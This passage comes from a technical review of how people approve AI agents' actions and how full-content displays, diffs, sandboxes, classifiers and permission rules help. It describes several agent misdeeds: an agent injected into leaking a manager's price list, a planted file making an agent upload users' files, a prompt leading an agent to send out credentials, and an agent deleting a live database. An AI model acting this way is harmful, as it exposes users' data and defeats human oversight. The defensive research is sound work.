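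Some of these reasons are more worrying than others. Reading less carefully inside a sandbox, with backups, is a sensible use of limited time rather than a failure of attention. Relying on an agent's good record is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but protects poorly against indirect prompt injection. Because people approve for different reasons, the researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This warning matters for systems that use past approvals to learn what to allow automatically.

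The survey gives some idea of how common these habits are:

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check write, delete or privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
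| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Respondents probably overstated how careful they are. In a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers caught a plainly dangerous command. These were different groups, and practitioners may well be more careful at work than paid testers, but so large a gap is hard to explain unless some respondents overrated their own attention. The researchers also think the share who have become less careful is likely an underestimate.

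Most respondents apparently save their attention for requests that look risky or unexpected. This is an efficient way to catch an agent that is about to delete a folder by mistake, but it works less well against manipulation inside a request that the person expects, such as the purchasing manager's reply to the supplier.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative after a refusal, but a person who suspects that refusing achieves nothing has one more reason to stop reading approval requests.

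### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A larger survey makes it less likely that the practitioners' own carelessness, rather than the approval prompts, is the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The types included reading passwords and other secrets, changing live systems and running destructive commands. Of the developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type.

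That total is high partly because a person could qualify through any of seven types of action. For single types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The last category, which is the closest to what an email-sending agent does, got the least scrutiny.

About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve the actions that produce it without close review. This is understandable, since reviewing code is an established part of their job and the code stays available for inspection. A command appears briefly in the middle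 of a task, and its effects may never show up in the code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to find a bad approval afterwards.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many such stories they hear and how many requests they approve. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. Where developers gave their agents more autonomy, they tended to review the remaining requests less closely.

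People who know more about security may be better at recognising that they don't review closely, and more willing to admit it, so the survey doesn't establish that reading about incidents makes people careless. Response quality is another concern. The survey paid six dollars and attracted 583 submissions, of which the researchers discarded 380, most because people had finished too quickly. If some careless respondents remained in the sample and tended to tick high values everywhere, they would make unrelated answers look connected.

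Both surveys cover software developers, so they provide little evidence about office workers who let an agent handle their mail. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Many of them therefore have no experience with the approvals that matter most for preventing leaked messages.

### Evidence from dialogs, browsers and hospitals

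The idea that people stop reading repeated prompts long predates AI agents, and writers on agents often borrow it from research in other settings. They frequently cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010). *Trained to Accept?* tested 12 versions of a consent dialog, with different wording and buttons, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that pointed to a voluntary choice made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. To distinguish considered answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help.

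They concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. If they are right, a person can be habituated to a prompt before seeing it for the first time. That would fit the testers who missed 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, since an approval prompt is another box with a button that lets the work continue. However, the experiment measured consent to a request with modest stakes, and accepting it was not necessarily a mistake. Its finding that the look of a dialog influences the answer applies well to approval prompts, but it didn't measure how many harmful actions people would approve.

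Research on browser warnings was more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome sent to their makers about more than 25 million warnings shown in ordinary use. The browsers show these warnings when a site seems to distribute malware, impersonate another site, or have a faulty security certificate.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users ignored |
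|---|---|
| Firefox: harmful software and impersonation | about a tenth |
| Chrome: harmful software and impersonation | about a quarter |
| Firefox: faulty certificate | about a third |
| Chrome: faulty certificate | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of three of the four kinds, contrary to the common belief that everyone clicks through. The difference between the two browsers' results for certificate warnings suggests that design matters, though the browsers also had different users and Firefox could remember an exception permanently. A remembered exception removes future warnings from the count, just as Claude Code's allow rules remove future prompts.

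The good results probably don't transfer to current approval prompts. These browser warnings appeared only when software had detected a specific sign of trouble, so most people saw them rarely, and they filled the whole page. They are more like a separate alert that a product shows only for suspicious actions. The browser study is a good reason not to assume that people will ignore such an alert.

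In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and declined further after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Less brain activity does not necessarily mean a worse decision, since people process any familiar picture with less activity, and someone lying in a scanner has no task to get back to.

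Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, came closer to everyday behaviour by following people with brain imaging and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition but recovered at least partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones, and their adherence to permission warnings fell substantially. This is the best older evidence for approval fatigue with agents, because people were deciding about permissions repeatedly and for their own purposes. The overnight recovery also suggests that an agent's approval log should record the time since the last prompt as well as the number of prompts so far. But an approver of tool calls sees new text in the same frame each time, and it is unclear whether people tune out only the frame or the text too.

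Hospitals have the longest experience with frequent alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Taken alone, these rates have the same weakness as the 93% for Claude Code, because many of the alerts may have been irrelevant to the patient.

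Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, also assessed whether overrides were appropriate. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate. The study provides a real counterpart to the imaginary pair of reviewers with identical approval rates. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts almost equally often (77.4% and 78.0%), but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney-function overrides.

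Doctors chose the drug themselves and know the patient, whereas an approver judges an action that an agent chose, often from a partial preview. An alert also shows the suspected problem, which most approval prompts do not. The override rates are therefore weak evidence of how often approvers err. The method would transfer more easily. A company could draw a sample of approved tool calls, with the full text of what ran, and have people who know the work judge whether each approval was right.

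## Full-content display and diff views

Full-content display shows the approver the full text of a tool call before it runs, whereas an audit of approved calls finds mistakes afterward. When an agent edits an existing document, a diff view shows only the parts the edit would change.

### From the tool call to the screen

Full-content display relies on trusted software, which here means a program that the agent can neither alter nor instruct. It may be part of the harness or a separate gateway between the agent and its tools. The procedure has six steps:

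1. The software stops the tool call and stores an exact copy.
2. It looks up whatever the arguments only point to. A mailing list becomes its members, a file name becomes the contents of the file, and the code for a shopping basket becomes the items in it.
3. It displays every argument. For an email, that means all recipients (including anyone who gets a copy), the subject, the whole body and each attachment.
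4. If something doesn't fit, the screen states how much is collapsed and lets the approver open it.
5. Anything the agent wrote about the call goes in a separate, labelled area.
6. After approval, the software executes the stored copy. If the agent submits different arguments, it needs a new approval.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that follows most of these steps. The title of its approval screen lists every recipient, and the gateway checks whether each one is new. Long values have a warning line and a button to expand them. The agent's explanation is collapsed by default and labeled untrusted. Once the approver agrees, the gateway runs its own stored copy of the action and returns an error if the agent sends arguments that don't match.

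The second step is the hardest to build. An attached spreadsheet can have several sheets, formulas and hidden rows, so the software has to choose how to display it, and any choice may leave something out. Designers of digital signatures ran into the same problem decades ago.

### What you see is what you sign

To sign a document digitally, software reduces it to a hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever the document changes, and combines the hash with the signer's secret key. Anyone can later check that the document still matches the signature, but a match doesn't prove that the signer saw the document. In the 1990s, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that signers be shown the content they are signing.

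Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong". A signer never sees the bits that the software signs, only one possible representation of them, and the recipient's computer may produce another. They propose a weaker requirement:

$$F_S(\text{doc}) \equiv F_V(\text{doc}).$$

$F_S$ stands for everything the signer's computer does to turn the bits into a picture, $F_V$ for the same process on the signature verifier's computer, and $\equiv$ for "has the same meaning as". The two pictures need not be identical. For example, an order sent by fax remains valid even if the recipient's copy is blurry, as long as the copy is complete and unambiguous.

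The approval prompt for an agent's email may show less than the recipient can open. If the auditor's file from the earlier example were a spreadsheet with the totals on the first sheet and the raw invoice rows on a hidden one, a preview of the first sheet would be accurate, but the auditor could unhide rows that the approver hadn't seen.

The display is also only as reliable as the computer that produces it. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely hard to verify that nobody has tampered with the machine. Similarly, an agent that can run commands on the approver's computer might be able to change the program that displays the approval prompt. Their own method works directly only for documents in basic unformatted characters, and an agent's plain-text email is likewise much easier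 to display faithfully than a formatted one.

Some signing systems don't display the content being signed. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis on Estonia's national identity card, describes people signing online without being able to verify the data, because the service supplies only a hash. This is convenient, but it doesn't protect the signer from a service that submits a hash of something else. Someone who approves a payment for basket `bsk_a1b2c3` is in much the same position, since the identifier doesn't show what the basket contains.

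### The European payment rule

Banks in the European Union must connect what a customer sees with what the customer approves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this "dynamic linking". When a customer approves an online payment, the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate a code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering, and it may accept each code only once. The introduction to the rule, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), names digital signatures as one way to produce the code.

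The EU is replacing the directive behind the rule, but most provisions of the new package will not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

This approach suits payments because two short fields, the payee and the amount, contain nearly everything the customer needs to check. An email's recipient corresponds to the payee, but no short field can represent its body. An approval linked only to the recipient and subject would remain valid if the agent rewrote the whole body, so the link has to cover every argument.

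When a customer approves several payments together, the rule for batches requires the code to be specific to the total and to the payees. Taken literally, this would allow the amounts in a batch of €900 to one firm and €100 to another to be swapped, since the total and the payees stay the same. A batch of emails would have the same weakness if the approval covered the list of recipients but not which message each of them gets.

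### Tying an approval to the evidence

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the link between an approval and an action to include everything the reviewer was given to judge the action by. In the paper's main example, a coding agent proposes a change to shared code, and a person reviews the diff, the test results, the output of automatic code checks and the project's rules before the change goes in.

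Only the commit adapter, a small program separate from the agent, holds the credential (such as a password or access token) needed to change the shared code. When the reviewer decides, the software adds a record to a ledger whose existing entries cannot be changed. The record includes a copy of the evidence, the reviewer's identity, the time, the version of the rules in force, a hash of the exact change, and the version of the software that drew the screen.

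Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

- The steps that led to this action included the required approval.
- The decision was made under the rules and records fixed at the start.
- The change about to go in has the same hash as the one in the record.
- If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that was permitted here.

If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action. A reviewer can edit the change before approving it. The record then contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result. For email, this would stop an agent from adding a recipient after the purchasing manager clicks "Send", because the altered message would have a different hash.

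The stored snapshot in *Agent-First Tool API*, described earlier, also locks in what will run. The new design adds a record of the evidence presented to the approver. After a leak, investigators could check this record to see whether the competitors' prices were included, which would help them distinguish hidden content from content that the approver overlooked. The record doesn't show whether anyone read the prices, and it omits anything the approver learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call or another window.

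The experiments tested only the record-keeping. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. The software reproduced the recorded hash for all 252,386 records that included the final text or code. It also correctly identified which of 999 artificial workflow plans had the necessary approvals. The experiments involved no reviewers and did not compare the software with a system in actual use. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a valid record does not mean the reviewer decided correctly.

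How reliably earlier decisions can be reused depends a lot on what the record includes. One study replayed 1,447 decisions about writing suggestions and reused an earlier decision whenever the preceding text and a few other details matched. This would have avoided 72% of the reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had decided. Either the details left out something the writers cared about, or the writers were inconsistent. A system that treats two emails as the same because they share a recipient and a subject would probably make similar mistakes.

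The design also fails if the agent can get the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. Such an agent could skip the adapter and act directly.

### One email, redesigned

Suppose the agent's reply to the supplier has a second recipient the purchasing manager didn't ask for. The body is 2,000 characters long, and the competitors' prices are in the fourth paragraph. The table compares a truncated preview of this tool call with a full-content display.

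| Part of the screen | Truncated preview | Full-content display |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Send email | Send email to 2 recipients |
| Recipients | orders@northfield.example and 1 other | orders@northfield.example (wrote the message you are answering); l.brandt@postbox.example (copy; not in this conversation; first message to this address) |
| Body | The first 140 characters | All 2,000 characters |
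| Attachments | Not mentioned | No attachments |
| Agent's description | "Confirms the delivery date", at the top | The same words, collapsed at the bottom and labelled "Written by the agent" |
| Button | Allow | Send to 2 recipients |

The message body may not fit on a phone screen. The screen could then show the first 600 characters above a line that reads "1,400 more characters", so the manager knows she has seen less than a third of the message.

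The redesign should help most with the second recipient. The address is short, and the manager probably knows whether she has ever heard of this person. The prices are now visible too, but she has to read as far as the fourth paragraph. Suppose she would notice the stranger's address 80% of the time and the prices 30% of the time, and that the two are independent (the figures are invented). She would then notice at least one of them in

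$$1 - (1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.3) = 0.86$$

of cases. If the email went only to the supplier, the figure would fall to 30%. An attacker who can collect the prices at the supplier's own address has no need of a second recipient.

A remark such as "first message to this address" might draw attention away from the body of the message, though research on code review is mildly reassuring. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers saw an existing comment that pointed out one bug. The comment did not make them overlook other types of bug, and it reminded them of a type they didn't usually look for.

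The best evidence from people remains the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which showing the exact arguments lowered unsafe approvals by an uncertain amount and made decisions slower and more demanding. In an October 2026 simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 language models acted as approvers. They refused 30% of harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the actual call, while also refusing 16% of harmless ones. Because the approvers were not people, we can't tell from these results how often a person would notice the same things.

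### How a diff view works

If an agent changes a few words in a long document, an approver shown the full content has to search the whole text for them. A diff view highlights the changes. The software splits both versions into units, such as words or lines, and finds the longest series of units they share, as in the earlier comparison of agents' plans with their logs. It marks the remaining units as deleted if they are in the old version and as inserted if they are in the new one.

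If an edit changes "Payment is due within 30 days of delivery" to "Payment is due within 60 days of receipt", the longest series of words that both sentences share in the same order is "Payment is due within days of". The diff therefore shows "30" and "delivery" as deleted and "60" and "receipt" as inserted.

To find the longest series, a program can fill in a table. Let $L(i,j)$ be the length of the longest series shared by the first $i$ words of the old version and the first $j$ words of the new one, with $L = 0$ when either number is zero. Then

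$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if word } i \text{ and word } j \text{ are the same,} \\ \max\{L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Tracing the table back from its last cell gives the series itself. The calculation involves no language model and no judgement about what matters, so the agent cannot choose which changes appear. But like the full display, it has to run in software the agent cannot alter.

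Now suppose an agent replaces 12 words in a 4,000-word document, each with one other word. The shared series has 3,988 words, and the diff consists of 12 deletions and 12 insertions. These would make little sense alone, so the view adds some of the surrounding text. With ten words on each side and the changes far apart, the approver reads

$$12 \times (1 + 1 + 20) = 264 \text{ words},$$

or 6.6% of the document's length. At 240 words a minute, that takes just over a minute, compared with about 17 minutes for the whole document. An approver who gives up after 300 words would have covered 7.5% of the full text but the entire diff.

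How much reading a diff saves depends on the size of the text units it compares. Many word processors treat a paragraph as a single block. If a document has 40 paragraphs of 100 words and the software compares whole paragraphs, 12 changes in 12 different paragraphs produce 2,400 words of diff, because each affected paragraph appears in both versions. The approver also has to find the changed word in each pair. A word-by-word comparison is therefore much more useful for contracts and letters.

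### Changes a diff view can't explain

A diff view needs an earlier version, and a new email has none, so the whole reply to the supplier would appear as one insertion, the same as full-content display. A diff becomes useful only if the manager asks for a revision, because it can then show what changed between drafts. But if she skimmed the first draft and missed the prices, the diff won't show them unless the revision changed them.

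A diff can also hide sensitive text that was in a document before the agent edited it. For example, a supplier briefing might have contained competitors' prices for months as internal notes. The agent corrects a delivery date and shares the file with the supplier. The diff shows only the new date, not the prices that the supplier can now read. For an action like this, the approval prompt has to show the whole document and everyone who will be able to open it.

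The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance, so an approver who judges risk by the amount of highlighted text can worry about the wrong edit. Deleting "not" from "The supplier may not disclose these prices" reverses its meaning. The surrounding words make that easy to see, but they help less when an edit affects text elsewhere. If the agent adds "except prices" to the definition of confidential information on page 1, it changes every clause that uses the term, and none of those clauses appears in the diff. Moving a harmless paragraph, however, produces a long deletion and an equally long insertion, because the diff only matches text that stays in the same order.

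A diff view saves the approver less reading as the agent changes more of the text. If an agent rewrites half of a 4,000-word report, the diff contains about 2,000 words of old text and 2,000 words of new text, so it is as long as the report. Review tools often collapse large diffs, which leaves the approver with another truncated preview.

### What reviewers miss in code diffs

Software developers have reviewed diffs for years, which gives some idea of how carefully people read them. The usual tools show the changed files in alphabetical order. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find.

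The researchers first analysed 219,476 proposed changes to 138 popular Java projects. Files shown earlier received more review comments than files shown later, even after allowing for how much code had changed and how many people commented. Comments are only a rough measure of attention. A project's most important files might also come early in the alphabetical order, although the researchers adjusted for test files, which tend to sort last and attract fewer comments.

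An experiment with 106 participants avoids that problem. Each participant reviewed a change to five short files, shown as diffs. The researchers put one bug in the first file and another in the last, and randomly assigned participants to see the files in that order or in reverse. They did not tell participants about the bugs.

One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, contrary to the comment above the code. Participants had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last. Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it. So if half the reviewers would find it in the first file, the odds are 1, and a reduction of 64% leaves

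$$\frac{0.36}{1 + 0.36} \approx 0.26,$$

or about one reviewer in four. Position made no difference to the other bug, a missing instruction that caused the program to calculate the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom. Fregnan and colleagues also found a significant difference between how long participants viewed the first file and the last.

A missing instruction of this kind breaks a familiar pattern, but reviewers can spot the discount bug only by comparing the code with its description. That may be why only the discount bug was harder to find at the end, though two bugs are too few to tell. If this explanation is right, approvers would likely have the same trouble with a leaked price list, because it also looks normal to anyone who doesn't compare it with what the supplier is allowed to know.

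Participants had access to all the code, fewer than 300 lines across five files, but could still miss a bug because of where it was. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines along a list, or that reviewers use up their working memory on the first files. They cite an earlier experiment in which working memory was linked to finding bugs that involve several places in the code, but only weakly to finding other bugs. An approver faces a similar task when the harm comes from how several of an agent's steps combine.

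The experiment does not measure the effect of a change's size, because everyone reviewed the same five files. The researchers expected position to matter less with two files and possibly more with many, but chose five partly because a longer review would have made more people drop out. It is also unclear how much position matters for the finished software. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), earlier studies did not establish whether files in some positions are more likely to need bug fixes later.

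Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first. But an agent that names its own files could control the order, as the researchers did when they renamed files to move them to the beginning or end of the list. If the prompt sorts files alphabetically, a manipulated agent could put the harmful one last. It would be safer for the harness to choose the order, for example by placing files that handle passwords or payments at the top.

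### Attention and the origin of the text

Showing an approver the full content or a diff does not guarantee that they will read it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even though it was fully displayed on the screen.

Even someone who reads every word may not know where the words came from. In the full display, the paragraph with the prices looks like any other part of the agent's reply. The manager could assume a colleague had agreed to share the prices, or that they were public. She would judge the paragraph differently if she knew the agent had copied it from an internal price list because of a request in the supplier's email.

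Researchers have proposed labels for this purpose that mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, for instance, and stay with it as the agent works. Wang and colleagues found eight academic papers with such designs, but none of the products or plugins in their survey let users see or set the labels. Some of the designs require little effort from users, so they doubt that effort is the only obstacle. In their view, the labels don't match how people think about data.

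The labels also tend to spread too far. Under the simplest rule, everything the agent writes after reading an outside email counts as influenced by it. One of the designs reduces the problem by carrying a label forward only if the labelled text affected the output. But the agent was answering the supplier's email, so the email affected the whole reply. The sentence confirming the delivery date and the paragraph listing the competitors' prices would still carry the same label.

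## Fewer prompts and deliberate friction

To protect approvers' attention, companies have mostly tried asking them less often, while some researchers want each approval to take more thought.

When a prompt disappears, software has to decide in the person's place. It can block a harmful request, pass it to a person, or let it run without asking. If software blocks a share $b$ of harmful requests and passes on a share $a$, and people stop a share $s$ of those they receive, then

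$$P(\text{stopped}) = b + a \times s.$$

When people approve every action, $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, so the outcome depends only on $s$, the product of the four conditions described earlier (visible, read, recognised, refused).

### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working directory, and it can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. The operating system enforces both limits, even on programs the agent starts. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt, and the user decides only whether to allow access outside it.

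In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The post doesn't say how many people or sessions this covers, or whether harmful actions became rarer.

With 84% fewer prompts, someone who used to answer 60 a day would answer about 10. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session, so that person might still miss five out of six dangerous commands.

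The remaining prompts may be more worth reading, though. Suppose five of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, and all five try to leave the sandbox. If sandboxing cuts the number of prompts to 160, the harmful share rises from 0.5% to $5/160 \approx 3.1\%$, which gives the approver more reason to stay alert.

Nobody reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox, where it can still ruin the files it is working on. The sandbox's boundary can also be in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent deleted a live database because its sandbox allowed changes to live systems during a development task.

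Data can also leave through an approved address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on its desktop agent, Cowork, in which a planted file contained instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through an address the product needs to function. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key except the session's own.

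The purchasing manager's email has the same problem. Her agent needs access to the mail service, and a rule that allows that access also allows the reply, whether or not it includes the competitors' prices.

Unlike approval, a sandbox still works when the user has been fooled. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's routine steps hid an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. A sandbox that blocks the agent's access to the credentials prevents this, whatever the user approves.

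### Automatic screening

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the emails and files the agent has read, which could contain injected instructions.

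A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| Test | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

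The second check prevents about 810 wrongful blocks per 10,000 ordinary calls, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through, to 17%. That is about nine of the 52 actions tested, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

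Few people seem to do that. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's test, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the product had also shown testers the missed commands, the total caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People were a poor backup here because they tended to miss the same commands as the software. They might do better if they saw only a few such commands and knew why they were seeing them, but this test can't show that. All the commands were plainly dangerous, so the 89% is little evidence of how well the classifier would catch less obvious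 problems, such as an unwanted paragraph in a polite email.

Among the flagged real sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. The users and tasks may have differed, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested resistance to indirect prompt injection for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The screening had little room to lower the success rate, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. Automatic review helped more clearly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with review.

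Auto mode lets some actions skip the classifier, including reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project. An agent could read a confidential price list without any check. A request to send email through an outside tool does go to the classifier, which receives the whole message instead of a truncated preview. The classifier could detect that the manager asked about a delivery date but the reply lists prices. But without the price list or the supplier's email, it has little information about whether the prices are confidential or why the agent included them.

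### Permissions with limits

"Always allow" options also reduce prompts, but a user who selects one for the email tool when sending a harmless brochure approves every later message, recipient and attachment too.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, offer narrower choices (this is a different team from the one that studied compromised agents). Their software, ConLeash, describes each tool call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A new call runs without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier permission on all four:

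$$\text{source} \sqsubseteq \text{source}', \quad \text{destination} \sqsubseteq \text{destination}', \quad \text{sensitivity} \sqsubseteq \text{sensitivity}', \quad \text{effects} \subseteq \text{effects}'.$$

Primed symbols describe the permission, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no broader than". If a user lets the agent search `/project/sales/`, a later search there runs immediately, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new prompt. Users can also write absolute rules, such as never sending files from outside the project, and later approvals do not override these rules.

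Before the experiment, 3 of the 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Each participant then did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary tool-wide permissions. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with tool-wide permissions. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under permissions granted earlier, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it.

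People therefore seem willing to grant lasting permission when they can limit it. But these figures are based on which buttons participants clicked, and don't show whether they recognised a harmful call when ConLeash prompted them again. The participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and more than half used agents every day.

ConLeash also performed well on 50 recorded work sessions, flagging 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission. Claude Code's auto mode flagged six. This is weak evidence about which is safer, because auto mode looks for dangerous actions, while Li and colleagues counted calls that crossed the boundaries ConLeash is designed to enforce. A fifth of all calls crossed a boundary, and many of those were probably ordinary work.

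If the purchasing manager allowed all emails to this supplier, the next reply that leaked a price list would go out without a prompt unless ConLeash detected that it contained more sensitive data than her permission covered. ConLeash relies on a language model to classify each call, so it could misclassify the reply.

### Rules written in advance

Yan tested broader rules in the simulated-day experiment mentioned earlier. One group approved every action. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten on to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the user's request. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

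| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

The rules reduced prompts but gave the weakest protection. They didn't reliably save time either, because participants had to write them first. All the methods had little effect on required work. Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions when approving each one, 96.9% with automated review, and about as many with rules.

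The cause was mostly how people used the rules. Of 140 rules, 114 said "ask", which postponed the decision. Across the 35 people in the group, there were 245 attempts at overreach. The rules blocked 31 automatically, allowed 15 and sent 199 to the participants, who refused 66. In the formula above,

$$\frac{31}{245} + \frac{199}{245} \times \frac{66}{199} \approx 0.127 + 0.812 \times 0.332 \approx 0.396.$$

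All the actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the task. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

At the prompt, people with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Selection could explain part of the gap, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. It can't explain all of it, because 60.4% of all overreach in the rules group ran, even counting the attempts that rules decided. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, or made the later prompts look like formalities, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

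Yan randomly assigned the first participants but later recruited more for the rules group only. Among the original participants, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action, so the later recruits didn't cause the result. The four categories were coarse, though, and narrower rules like those in ConLeash might lead people to decide more in advance.

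People in the automated-review group answered 10 prompts instead of 18. Seven of the 10 were overreach, and the group approved 46.1% of these, no better than the 40.3% in the group with more prompts (the difference is 5.8 points, give or take about 8 if every decision is independent). This suggests that people don't automatically use the attention they save to recognise bad requests. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

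### Choosing when to ask

Checks can also be better timed. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on longer tasks. The participants followed a recurring pattern of checking the work, looking back for the error, telling the agent what to correct, and waiting while it redid the affected steps. The researchers' model places checks to minimize the expected total time.

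A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent takes $t$ seconds per step, and each step goes wrong with probability $p$. The person checks after every $k$ steps, which takes $c$ seconds. If something is wrong, finding the error takes $d$ seconds for each step since the last check, correcting it takes $f$ seconds, and the agent repeats all $k$ steps, this time without a mistake. The expected time is

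$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\Bigl[kt + c + \bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)(kd + f + kt)\Bigr].$$

Take 12 steps of 20 seconds, an error rate of 10%, 15 seconds per check, 5 seconds per step to find an error, and 30 seconds to correct it (all invented):

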